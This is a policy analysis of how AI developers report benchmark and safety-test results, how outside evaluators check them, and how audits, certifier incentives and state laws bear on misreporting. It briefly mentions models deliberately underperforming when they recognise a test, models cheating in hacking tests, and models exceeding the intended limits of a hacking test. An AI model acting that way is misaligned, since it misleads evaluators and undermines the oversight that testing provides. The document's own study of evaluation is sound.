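A developer can report every score correctly and still look closer to the leaders than it is. In April 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond. But DeepSeek's data put V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, then about eight months old.

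The choice of tests accounts for the disagreement. CAISI used nine, and three of them did not appear in DeepSeek's report. On those three, V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by wide margins:

- It scored 44% against 60% on PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language.
- It scored 46% against 63% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.
- It scored 32% against 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges.

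On the other six tests V4 was slightly ahead on average.

CAISI combined the results with item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students. The method gives each model an ability, *θ*, and each task a difficulty, *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

On CAISI's scale, which converts *θ* into larger numbers, V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. That gap means Opus 4.6's odds of solving any given task are about three times V4's. If Opus 4.6 solves a task half the time, V4 solves it about a quarter of the time.

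The eight-month figure depends partly on how CAISI weighted the subjects it tested. It gave five subjects equal weight, but used only one set of tasks for hacking and one for abstract reasoning, and V4 did badly in both subjects. Giving those two subjects less weight would shorten the estimated lag. CAISI is also part of the US government, which has a stake in the American lead, although it committed to its set of tests beforehand and ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings.

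DeepSeek may not have hidden anything. It could not have run PortBench, because CAISI keeps it private, and its model may be better at science and mathematics than at long programming or hacking tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* made a similar comparison across leading developers and found no significant difference, so DeepSeek's case may not be typical.

CAISI partly confirmed the claims of another Chinese developer, Z.ai, which had gone public in January 2026 and had a reason to impress investors. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests and that its capability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly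 weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%.

CAISI tried to get the best results from GLM-5.2 by using Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests; scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also reproduced two of the company's published results. Poor test setup is therefore unlikely to explain the whole shortfall, though Z.ai might still get better results with its own harness.

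### Claims of danger that outsiders confirmed

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders could not count the software flaws it had found, but they could test how well it attacked computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, though the model failed to complete one simulated network, "Cooling Tower". The institute later tested a newer version, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and another network, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, but they do not verify the company's count of thousands of flaws.

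Other developers soon had models that could do some of the same work. The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber test, would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

The British institute had expected no model released in 2026 to break into its hardest simulated network, but OpenAI's next models did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In its December 2026 post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute said the result supported OpenAI's "Critical"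 rating of both models' hacking ability.

The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards in their public versions. Even so, the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because it had seen the models do original security research and suspected they could do more, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 39% of Irregular's "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones.

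Like Anthropic's claims about Mythos, OpenAI's rating could serve as advertising. The outside result shows that OpenAI had good grounds for the rating, whatever its reasons for publishing it.

### When outsiders get more from a model

A developer that runs a test to show its model is safe may be content with a low score. Outsiders have sometimes obtained much higher scores from the same model.

The best-known case concerns RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from METR on which a score of 1 very roughly matches a human expert. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from early 2025, describes safety tests in which the new model scored 0.24 on part of RE-Bench and its predecessor, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.21. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) points out that METR had earlier got 0.51 from the predecessor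 on the same tasks. METR's score for the predecessor was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, which is ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic found between the two models.

Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because the two used different infrastructure. In an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic should have reported METR's result and explained the gap, but admitted not having investigated how much of the gap came from how METR reports scores. These scores are now out of date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 0.97, though on a pass-or-fail version of the tasks that uses a different scale.

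Anthropic also published a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%. Anthropic therefore reported a higher score than outside evaluators on a test that helps to sell a model, and a lower score on a test of whether it might be dangerous. This pattern would appear if a developer wanted to impress customers and reassure regulators, or if its staff spent months improving its launch results and a few days on its safety tests. Results from one model are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

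Google DeepMind reported that a model scored about 0.15 on a test of its ability to do AI research, based on a single attempt. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Both figures can describe the same model. A model with a 15% chance of success on each attempt would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. Extra attempts can make a product look better than it is, but for a dangerous ability the higher figure is often more relevant, because an attacker can keep trying.

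Meta's tests of hacking ability were even less accurate. Language models scored poorly on its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, and the company concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity in their current state. When other researchers used standard methods to improve performance, letting the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. In the next version of the benchmark, Meta mentioned the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept the same method.

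Weak elicitation and intentional understatement can produce identical scores, so evidence of intent has to come from what the developer knew and did. DeepMind's correction made its model look more capable, which is evidence against a wish to hide ability. Anthropic disclosed that its scores differed from METR's, but not by how much. Meta has the weakest excuse, because it knew of the problem and used the method again. That was poor practice, but it does not prove that Meta wanted a low score, since keeping an old method also takes less work than building a new one.

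Stein-Perlman calls some of these examples cherry-picked and says that public information is too limited for a systematic analysis. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found the same problem in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which described the elicitation conditions well. Readers therefore cannot tell how hard a developer tried to draw out a model's capabilities, and nobody knows how common understatement is. The safety group Redwood Research also considers it plausible that a model would underperform on purpose when it recognises a test.

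Developers can also omit a model's strengths. Z.ai published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, but CAISI found that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking, about level with Claude Opus 4.6. Z.ai may never have run such tests. It also had no obvious commercial reason to advertise that anyone could download its model and use it to attack computers.

Outside scores can also misrepresent what a model can do. Testers usually limit how much computing a model may use on a task, and UK AISI found that raising the limit changes both a model's measured capability and the apparent pace of progress. The institute also found models cheating in all of its hacking tests, which can raise scores. METR said it could not tell how capable DeepSeek-V3 would be with much more effort. When a developer's score and an outside score differ, the higher one is usually the better guide to what the model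 can do, provided the model did not cheat or see the answers beforehand.

### Models that the public cannot use

Some scores differ because the developer and the outside evaluator tested different versions of a model. In December 2024 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 could score over 25% on the mathematics test FrontierMath, on which every model then available scored below 2%. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI measured about 10%. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* explains that the higher figure probably came from a version that used more computing power.

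OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI used an updated set of problems. Chen had said that the 25% result came from "aggressive" computing settings. The claim was therefore probably true of the system OpenAI tested, but a customer who remembered only the 25% would have expected too much of the system that went on sale.

A developer's products can also make the developer look less capable than it is. In July 2026, CAISI published scores for Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, alongside scores for two models that anyone could buy. For all three, CAISI had switched off the additional safeguards that block some requests.

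| Test | Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | Claude Opus 4.8 (public) | GPT-5.5 (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (programming) | 80.1% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 65.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 92.9% | 90.9% | 95.5% |

A rival that judged Anthropic by Opus 4.8 would have underestimated the company's ability by 17 to 19 points on the programming and hacking tests. It would have seen almost no difference on GPQA Diamond, because all three models scored near the maximum. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so it was not concealing this gap. But outsiders did not know about its later Model 2 until the company chose to disclose it.

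The table also shows how comparing products can give a false picture of a race. OpenAI's public model, GPT-5.5, was 17 points ahead of Anthropic's public model on PortBench. It was about level with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on PortBench and one of the hacking tests, and well behind it on the other. OpenAI may also have had stronger unreleased models, which the table leaves out. Two developers can therefore be near parity in what they have built while one looks well ahead in what it sells, or the reverse.

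Outsiders who test a model before its release depend on the developer for the version they receive. If UK AISI had stopped after its first test of Mythos Preview, it would have recorded that the model could not complete Cooling Tower, which a newer version later completed. There is no sign that Anthropic held back a better version to make the model look less capable, but a developer could do so without changing the test.

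### Whether a closer race changes the gap

None of these comparisons shows misreporting increasing as rivals draw level. Epoch AI's data cover one model per developer and do not follow any developer over time. Published scores exceeded Epoch AI's by an average of 1.1 points for the three leading models, which were close together, and 1.2 points for the other four with self-reported scores. The standard errors are large enough that a real difference of almost 4 points between the two groups could have gone unnoticed.

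The 2026 scores also do not support the parity hypothesis, that close competition leads developers to inflate their results. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within a point of each other on GPQA Diamond, and their developers' figures were within 0.2 points of Artificial Analysis's. However, rivals and customers could easily repeat this test.

DeepSeek was behind the American leaders, but the tests in its report made it look nearly level with them. If DeepSeek chose the tests for that reason, its case fits the argument that a laggard can gain more from a large exaggeration than a close rival can. However, the Chinese developers whose claims CAISI checked were all behind, and CAISI did not publish the same kind of comparison for two developers in a close race.

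A proper test would compare published and independent scores across many releases from developers with and without a close rival. Suppose each comparison had a standard error of 2.5 points, slightly below Epoch AI's average of 2.7, and developers with a close rival inflated their scores by one point more than the others. Researchers would need about 100 comparisons from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and Epoch AI's table has eight in total.

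## What third-party testing does to the incentive to misreport

Third-party testing can correct a misleading claim after a developer makes it, but it would do more good by deterring such claims. Whether it deters them depends on what a developer can still gain from a false impression when it knows someone else will measure its system, and on how much control it has over that measurement.

### What a test adds to a claim

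Take again firm A, which has a 30% chance of being strong, and firm B, which enters A's market unless it thinks that chance is above 40%. B learned nothing from A's own announcement. Now suppose an independent laboratory tests A's model once and publishes the result. A strong model passes 90% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. After a pass, B should put the chance that A is strong at

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66,

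so it stays out. After a failure, the chance drops to 5% and B enters. A strong firm can now keep B out nine times in ten, which it could never do by talking.

If B knows that A could have taken the test for free, it will treat a missing result as a failure, which is how unravelling begins. But Stahl and Strausz (2017) show that this depends on who orders the test. Buyers suspect a seller without a certificate of hiding low quality when the seller orders the test, but learn nothing from a missing certificate when buyers order it. So a developer that declines a test its rivals have taken invites suspicion, while one whose models a government institute chose not to test does not.

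Testing can deter false claims before anyone checks them. Suppose a weak developer gains 8 if customers believe its exaggeration, but loses 10 in later business if an outside test exposes it. If the chance of exposure is *d*, the developer gains 8(1 − *d*) − 10*d* on average by lying, which is positive only while *d* is below about 44%. A tester who checked half of all claims, chosen unpredictably, would make this lie unprofitable. Similarly, in the early-warning model of two competing labs, a warning was most credible when the rival could soon check it.

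### How a developer can weaken a test

These benefits depend on the laboratory testing A once and publishing whatever it finds. Suppose instead that A can repeat the test in private and publish only a pass. A weak model has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once in five independent attempts, and a strong one will almost certainly pass at least once. After a published pass, the chance that A is strong is then only 39%, so B enters. The test no longer helps even a strong firm that passed on its first attempt. With four attempts, the chance that A is strong would be 42%, and B would stay out.

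A developer can get this effect without repeating the same test. It can approach several testers, submit several versions of its model, or wait until a better version is ready, and then mention only the result it likes. It can also train the model on material that resembles the test, as in the Cohere experiment with LMArena's data.

A developer can more easily use third-party testing to make its model look harmless than to make it look capable. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the ability to do so, however the test was arranged, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have been tested by someone who lacked time, tools or skill. Suppose 30% of new models have some dangerous ability. A thorough test finds it 90% of the time, a hurried test finds it 30% of the time, and neither gives false alarms. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is 4% if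 the test was thorough but 23% if it was hurried. Most readers will see only that an independent tester found nothing, so the developer gains by handing over its model just a few days before launch.

Testers may hesitate to complain about such treatment. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe the models risk losing that access or facing legal threats, according to research reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Some of those researchers have called for a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to punish evaluators who act in good faith.

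### Why a paid certifier may reveal little

A tester that charges for its work has its own reasons to withhold information. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), Lizzeri studied certifiers that learn the quality of a seller's product and then choose how much to reveal. In a range of settings, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether the product meets a minimal standard.

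For example, suppose the four firms with products of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4 can no longer prove that quality themselves and must go to a single certifier, which can measure it exactly at no cost. As before, buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth.

If the certifier publishes exact grades and charges every firm the same fee, it can collect at most 3 in total. At a fee of 1, for instance, the firms with quality 2, 3 and 4 each buy a grade, but the firm with quality 1 does not, because a grade would only confirm that its quality is the lowest.

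Now suppose the certifier awards the same "approved" label to any firm that pays. If buyers assume that a firm without the label has the lowest quality, 1, each firm will pay up to 1.5 for it, because the label raises its price from 1 to the average of 2.5. All four firms buy the label only to avoid being taken for the worst, and the certifier collects 6, but buyers learn nothing about any firm's quality.

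The certifier could also collect 6 from honest grades if it charged more for better ones, with fees of 0, 1, 2 and 3. But a certifier that earns more from high grades is tempted to award too many of them, as regulators accused credit-rating agencies of doing before the financial crisis of 2007–09. Reformers responded with flat fees, paid in advance whatever the rating. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, prove that a certifier limited to flat fees can earn just as much by making its grades less precise. The reform therefore removes one reason to inflate grades but gives a profit-seeking certifier a reason to reveal less. Their model leaves out dishonest certifiers, so it cannot show which problem is worse.

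*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) finds that a certifier that reveals almost nothing gives sellers little reason to bribe it, although buyers need more disclosure when quality depends on the seller's effort. Sellers are also more willing to volunteer for a vague certificate. *Coarse Grades* compares the voluntary American label Energy Star, which indicates only that a product has met a standard, with the compulsory EnergyGuide, which gives the product's exact energy use. A developer that expects a middling result might likewise agree to a pass-or-fail test but refuse a ranking.

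Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, as Lizzeri also found. In the example, a rival certifier could offer the firm with quality 4 an exact grade for a fee of 1. The firm would keep 3 instead of 1, and its departure would lower the value of the "approved" label for everyone else. But sellers with a choice of certifiers can also look for a lenient one. Research on credit ratings compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

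### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites that research on credit ratings, among other evidence, and reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor, who would measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, less than the measurements should have cost, so some auditors had probably not taken the measurements.

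The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
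- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more, with fees between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system. The figures for particles in boiler smoke showed the clearest signs of fraud. A dishonest auditor would want a reading that was legal but not suspiciously low, so the researchers counted readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

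| System | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Repeat readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment and central payment | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, while repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the heaviest penalties.

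Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found an improvement under the new rules even when they compared each auditor only with itself. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell from the experiment how much each change contributed, although other evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy helped.

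Repeating a fifth of the readings is a substantial threat to an auditor who invents several. If an auditor invents ten, and each has a 20% chance of being repeated, there is an 89% chance that the colleges will repeat at least one.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that a tester's integrity tends to depend on how it is hired and paid. Without any new technology, an AI company could pay into a common fund, accept whichever qualified tester the fund assigned, and let a second tester repeat some of the work.

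Other parts of the Gujarat experiment are harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and most could replace one another. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model's ability to hack or to do AI research, so random assignment might mean choosing between two or three. Gujarat's auditors and engineering colleges also measured the same chemicals with the same methods, whereas two honest AI testers can get scores ten points apart because they use different harnesses. A bonus for agreeing with each other might only lead them to make the same mistakes.

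Factories took the audits seriously because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories. An unfavorable report from an AI tester usually only embarrasses the developer, unless a law attaches further consequences to it.

Every factory also wanted a low reading, whereas an AI developer may want a high score on a coding test and a low one on a test of biological weapons capability. A tester who knows which result the developer wants can look harder for errors that favor it, but rules that prevent inflated scores do little to ensure that anyone has tried hard enough to get a dangerous model to show what it can do.

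### What testers may see and publish today

The payment problem is smaller for METR than it was for Gujarat's auditors. METR relies mainly on donations and has accepted no money from AI companies, and it cannot take gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models and depends on their cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models' capabilities since 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with a developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers did not take part.

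In its most ambitious exercise, in early 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could decide which of its private information appeared in the report, and before approving any, it could withdraw without the public being told.

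When developers can withdraw from a test silently, readers can infer much less from a lack of published results. A developer with bad results can leave, and readers who do not know that it took part cannot treat its absence as bad news. METR accepted this term partly to keep good relations with the companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its findings, and its openness about these compromises is reassuring, but the compromises resemble what one would expect from a certifier that depends on voluntary participation.

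A reviewer can also see evidence that it cannot pass on. When METR checked Anthropic's assessment of automated AI research, it saw an internal review of the assessment, some results from monitoring for faster research, and the questions from the staff survey. It also read a version that included five passages Anthropic had redacted for the public. Readers can learn whether METR agreed with the conclusion, but they cannot judge all the evidence for themselves.

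Government institutes depend less on developers for money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) brings together the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the United States. Its members can test open-weight models without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4, but they need a developer's help to examine an unreleased model. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible by default, including enough detail for others to judge the quality of a test. According to a UK AISI summary, the Canadian institute would withhold material such as hacking datasets and new ways around a model's safeguards.

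Benchmark owners such as ARC Prize and LMArena can publish their findings on any model sold to the public, but LMArena does not publish scores for versions that developers never release.

Developers say they welcome outside testers, mainly for claims about danger. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, recommends third-party assessments of critical safety capabilities and protections "where appropriate". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes them as a way to confirm or add to the evidence for such claims. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says assessments increasingly need to disclose the system tested, its harness and tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. OpenAI's own launch table for Astra would have been harder to misread if it had disclosed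 the same details.

### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that published information will never be enough, because many important details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret. They propose giving independent auditors secure access to those details so they can publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. Auditors would examine the whole company, including systems it uses only internally, since a model can do harm even if it is never sold.

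The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 is the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- Level 2 gives auditors more private information and relies less on the company's statements. They also assess risks across the company.
- Level 3 requires auditors to take still less for granted, but nobody yet has the technical and organisational means to do it.
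- Level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. By their own account, then, no audit available today can rule out deliberate deception by a developer. A level 2 audit could still catch much ordinary misreporting, because the auditors might see training records, the company's allocation of computing power and the minutes of its decisions, and could interview staff. Removing every trace of a failed test from the company's records is much harder than leaving it out of a launch announcement.

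Other parts of the plan address the weaknesses seen in Gujarat and in credit ratings. Standard contracts would keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking only those the company selected. Their findings would lapse when the system changed too much. A separate body would inspect the auditors, much as an American board has overseen the auditors of public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

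It is less settled who should pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain work if governments adopted the plan. That is a reason to examine the details closely, but they also know best what developers have kept from them.

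### Cost, secrecy and leaks

Testing a frontier model takes scarce experts, a lot of computing and time that a developer in a close race may not want to give up. In an account of discussions between evaluators, UK AISI acknowledges that evaluators have to choose which measurements to make. Testers can check a random sample, as the engineering colleges did. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay for more testing through a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. This resembles Gujarat's central payments. But the Forum belongs to the companies, so somebody else would need to choose the testers. Otherwise, the companies would together have the influence that each factory used to have alone.

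Developers also fear that a tester will reveal an unreleased model to their rivals. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR gives each such model a code name and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see its answers. Staff practise deflecting questions and have guidance on how calendar entries, thin walls and bets on public prediction markets could reveal what they know. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers, and that an auditor can visit the company's premises to inspect the most sensitive material.

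These precautions answer much of the objection, though the description of them is METR's own. They include telling staff not to comment on developers based on private information and, outside official statements, to avoid saying, for example, that no company has anything close to a certain ability. The drawback is that if a developer exaggerated what an unreleased model could do, the outsiders who knew the truth would often have to keep quiet.

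Testing can also be dangerous. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a hacking test. Such tests sometimes run with weakened safeguards so that testers can measure the models' underlying ability. OpenAI treated the incidents as a reason to cooperate more closely with testers. Safe testing will need stronger containment, which makes it more expensive and may leave fewer organisations able to do it.

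### Tests with hidden questions

If developers train their models towards public tests, an obvious defence is to keep the questions secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores what might follow, using a simulated market of six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. In each of 40 monthly rounds, the companies divide their budgets, the evaluator publishes scores, and everyone else responds. The companies, the regulator and the funders are controlled by language models in some runs and by fixed rules in others.

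Dave and colleagues measured the gap between each published score and how well the model served consumers who needed the skills the benchmark was meant to test. They then replaced 13 public benchmarks with hidden ones. In ten runs with language models, the average gap shrank on ten benchmarks but grew on the three for instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In 50 runs with fixed rules, the average gap shrank on nine and grew on four.

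The gap can grow because hidden questions may weight skills differently from public ones. Suppose a public medical test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%. A model that scores 40 for knowledge and 60 for reasoning gets 47 overall. If the hidden version weights knowledge at only 45%, the same model gets 51, although it is no more useful to a doctor. In the simulation, companies had invested heavily in reasoning because most benchmarks rewarded it, so a hidden test that gave reasoning more weight inflated their scores.

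This result depends heavily on the simulation's assumption that memorised questions, training towards the test and differences in the hidden questions can be treated as a single change in the weights. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only how the evaluator reported results, the consistent pattern disappeared. The simulation therefore cannot show how well secrecy stops developers from training towards a test, but it gives evaluators a reason to check that hidden questions measure the same thing as the public ones.

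The researchers also simulated an evaluator with a conflict of interest. Companies could pay to submit up to ten entries per round, with only the best one counting, and could pay for early information about new benchmarks. In two runs with language models, the average gap between scores and usefulness widened by 0.011 and 0.008. These changes are small, given that most skills started between 0.25 and 0.55, and two runs are too few to estimate the typical effect. The effect on market concentration is even less certain. Concentration fell in those two runs but rose in 30 runs with fixed rules, and the rise could easily be due to chance.

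Real evaluators face similar conflicts. Dave and colleagues cite OpenAI's support for FrontierMath as a case where a developer might learn about a benchmark before its rivals. They regard their results as hypotheses for others to test on real leaderboards.

### Whether misreporting stops or moves

A developer that can no longer exaggerate on one test may exaggerate on another. Take again two equally good models that compete on 20 tests, with luck deciding each one. If an independent body publishes the results of 15, each developer still has a 97% chance of finding at least one win among the other five. DeepSeek's report on V4 is consistent with this. The published score that CAISI checked held up, but the model trailed badly on tests the report had left out.

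Testing one claim does not always move misreporting to others. If a developer already exaggerates everything as far as it dares, the test simply removes one exaggeration. Misreporting moves when developers need a headline result and will take it from whichever test is still unchecked, or when an honest result on one test leads readers to trust the untested claims beside it. The Gujarat experiment cannot settle how common this is, because the reported fall in pollution covers substances the auditors were measuring, and factories may have let others increase.

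Third-party testing probably reduces overstatement overall, rather than only shifting it to other claims. Customers care most about a few skills, such as programming, and can test those themselves once a model is on sale. Exaggerating a result on an obscure benchmark also benefits a developer less than exaggerating one on a famous benchmark. New exaggeration is most likely in claims about unreleased models, future products and the developer's own private tests.

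Testers could make that retreat harder by choosing which scores to check at random. If a developer publishes 40 scores, five of them false, and a tester then draws eight to repeat, the tester has about a 69% chance of picking at least one false score. The developer cannot protect itself by moving its exaggerations to other scores, because it does not know in advance which ones will be checked. The tester would need access to the developer's private tests and would have to publish the number of scores it had checked.

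Repeating a random sample of published tests does much less against understatement. A developer that never ran a demanding test for biological weapons has no score to check, and one that ran a weak test may have reported its low score accurately. If outsiders check only published scores, a developer that wants to look harmless can respond by measuring less. To change that incentive, the tester would have to choose which dangerous abilities to look for, receive the strongest version of the model, and have enough time to draw those abilities out.

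## Legal penalties for false claims and compulsory audits

Voluntary testers can embarrass a developer, but they cannot fine it or force it to be tested. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that forbid some misleading statements about AI, and Illinois will also require audits. Whether these laws deter a developer depends on what it expects to gain and lose from a false claim.

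### When a false claim still pays

Let *G* be the developer's gain from a false claim, *d* the chance of exposure, *F* the fine, and *R* the business it would lose once people stopped trusting it. Assume it keeps the gain even if exposed, perhaps because customers have already signed contracts. The false claim pays if

*G* > *dF* + *dR*.

Even if a false claim is certain to be exposed, a $1 million fine would cost a firm with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue, which is less than it takes in each day.

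Suppose the claim would bring in an extra $5 million and has a 20% chance of exposure. Without any fine, exposure would have to cost the firm $25 million in lost business to make the claim unprofitable. The fine lowers that to $24 million, so nearly all of the deterrence has to come from reputational damage or some larger legal liability.

Better detection deters false claims more than a fine of this size. If the chance of exposure rose to 40%, a reputational loss of $11.5 million would be enough. An official finding can also increase that loss, since customers who would dismiss a rival's complaint may believe a court.

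A fixed fine deters exaggeration least in a decisive race between firms near parity. These firms gain the most from a small exaggeration but face the same maximum fine as firms with little to gain.

### What the state laws forbid

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It prohibits them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they do.

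The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity alone does not excuse a careless claim. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fine, which is at most $1 million per violation. The ban also covers smaller frontier developers, but only the larger ones can be fined under the act.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Amendments added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the example above, a $10 million fine would have reduced the necessary reputational loss to $15 million. An earlier version of the bill would also have required yearly independent audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

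The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same ban and exception, but allows larger fines for repeated violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also has the ban and exception, and adds the audit.

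| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
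| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

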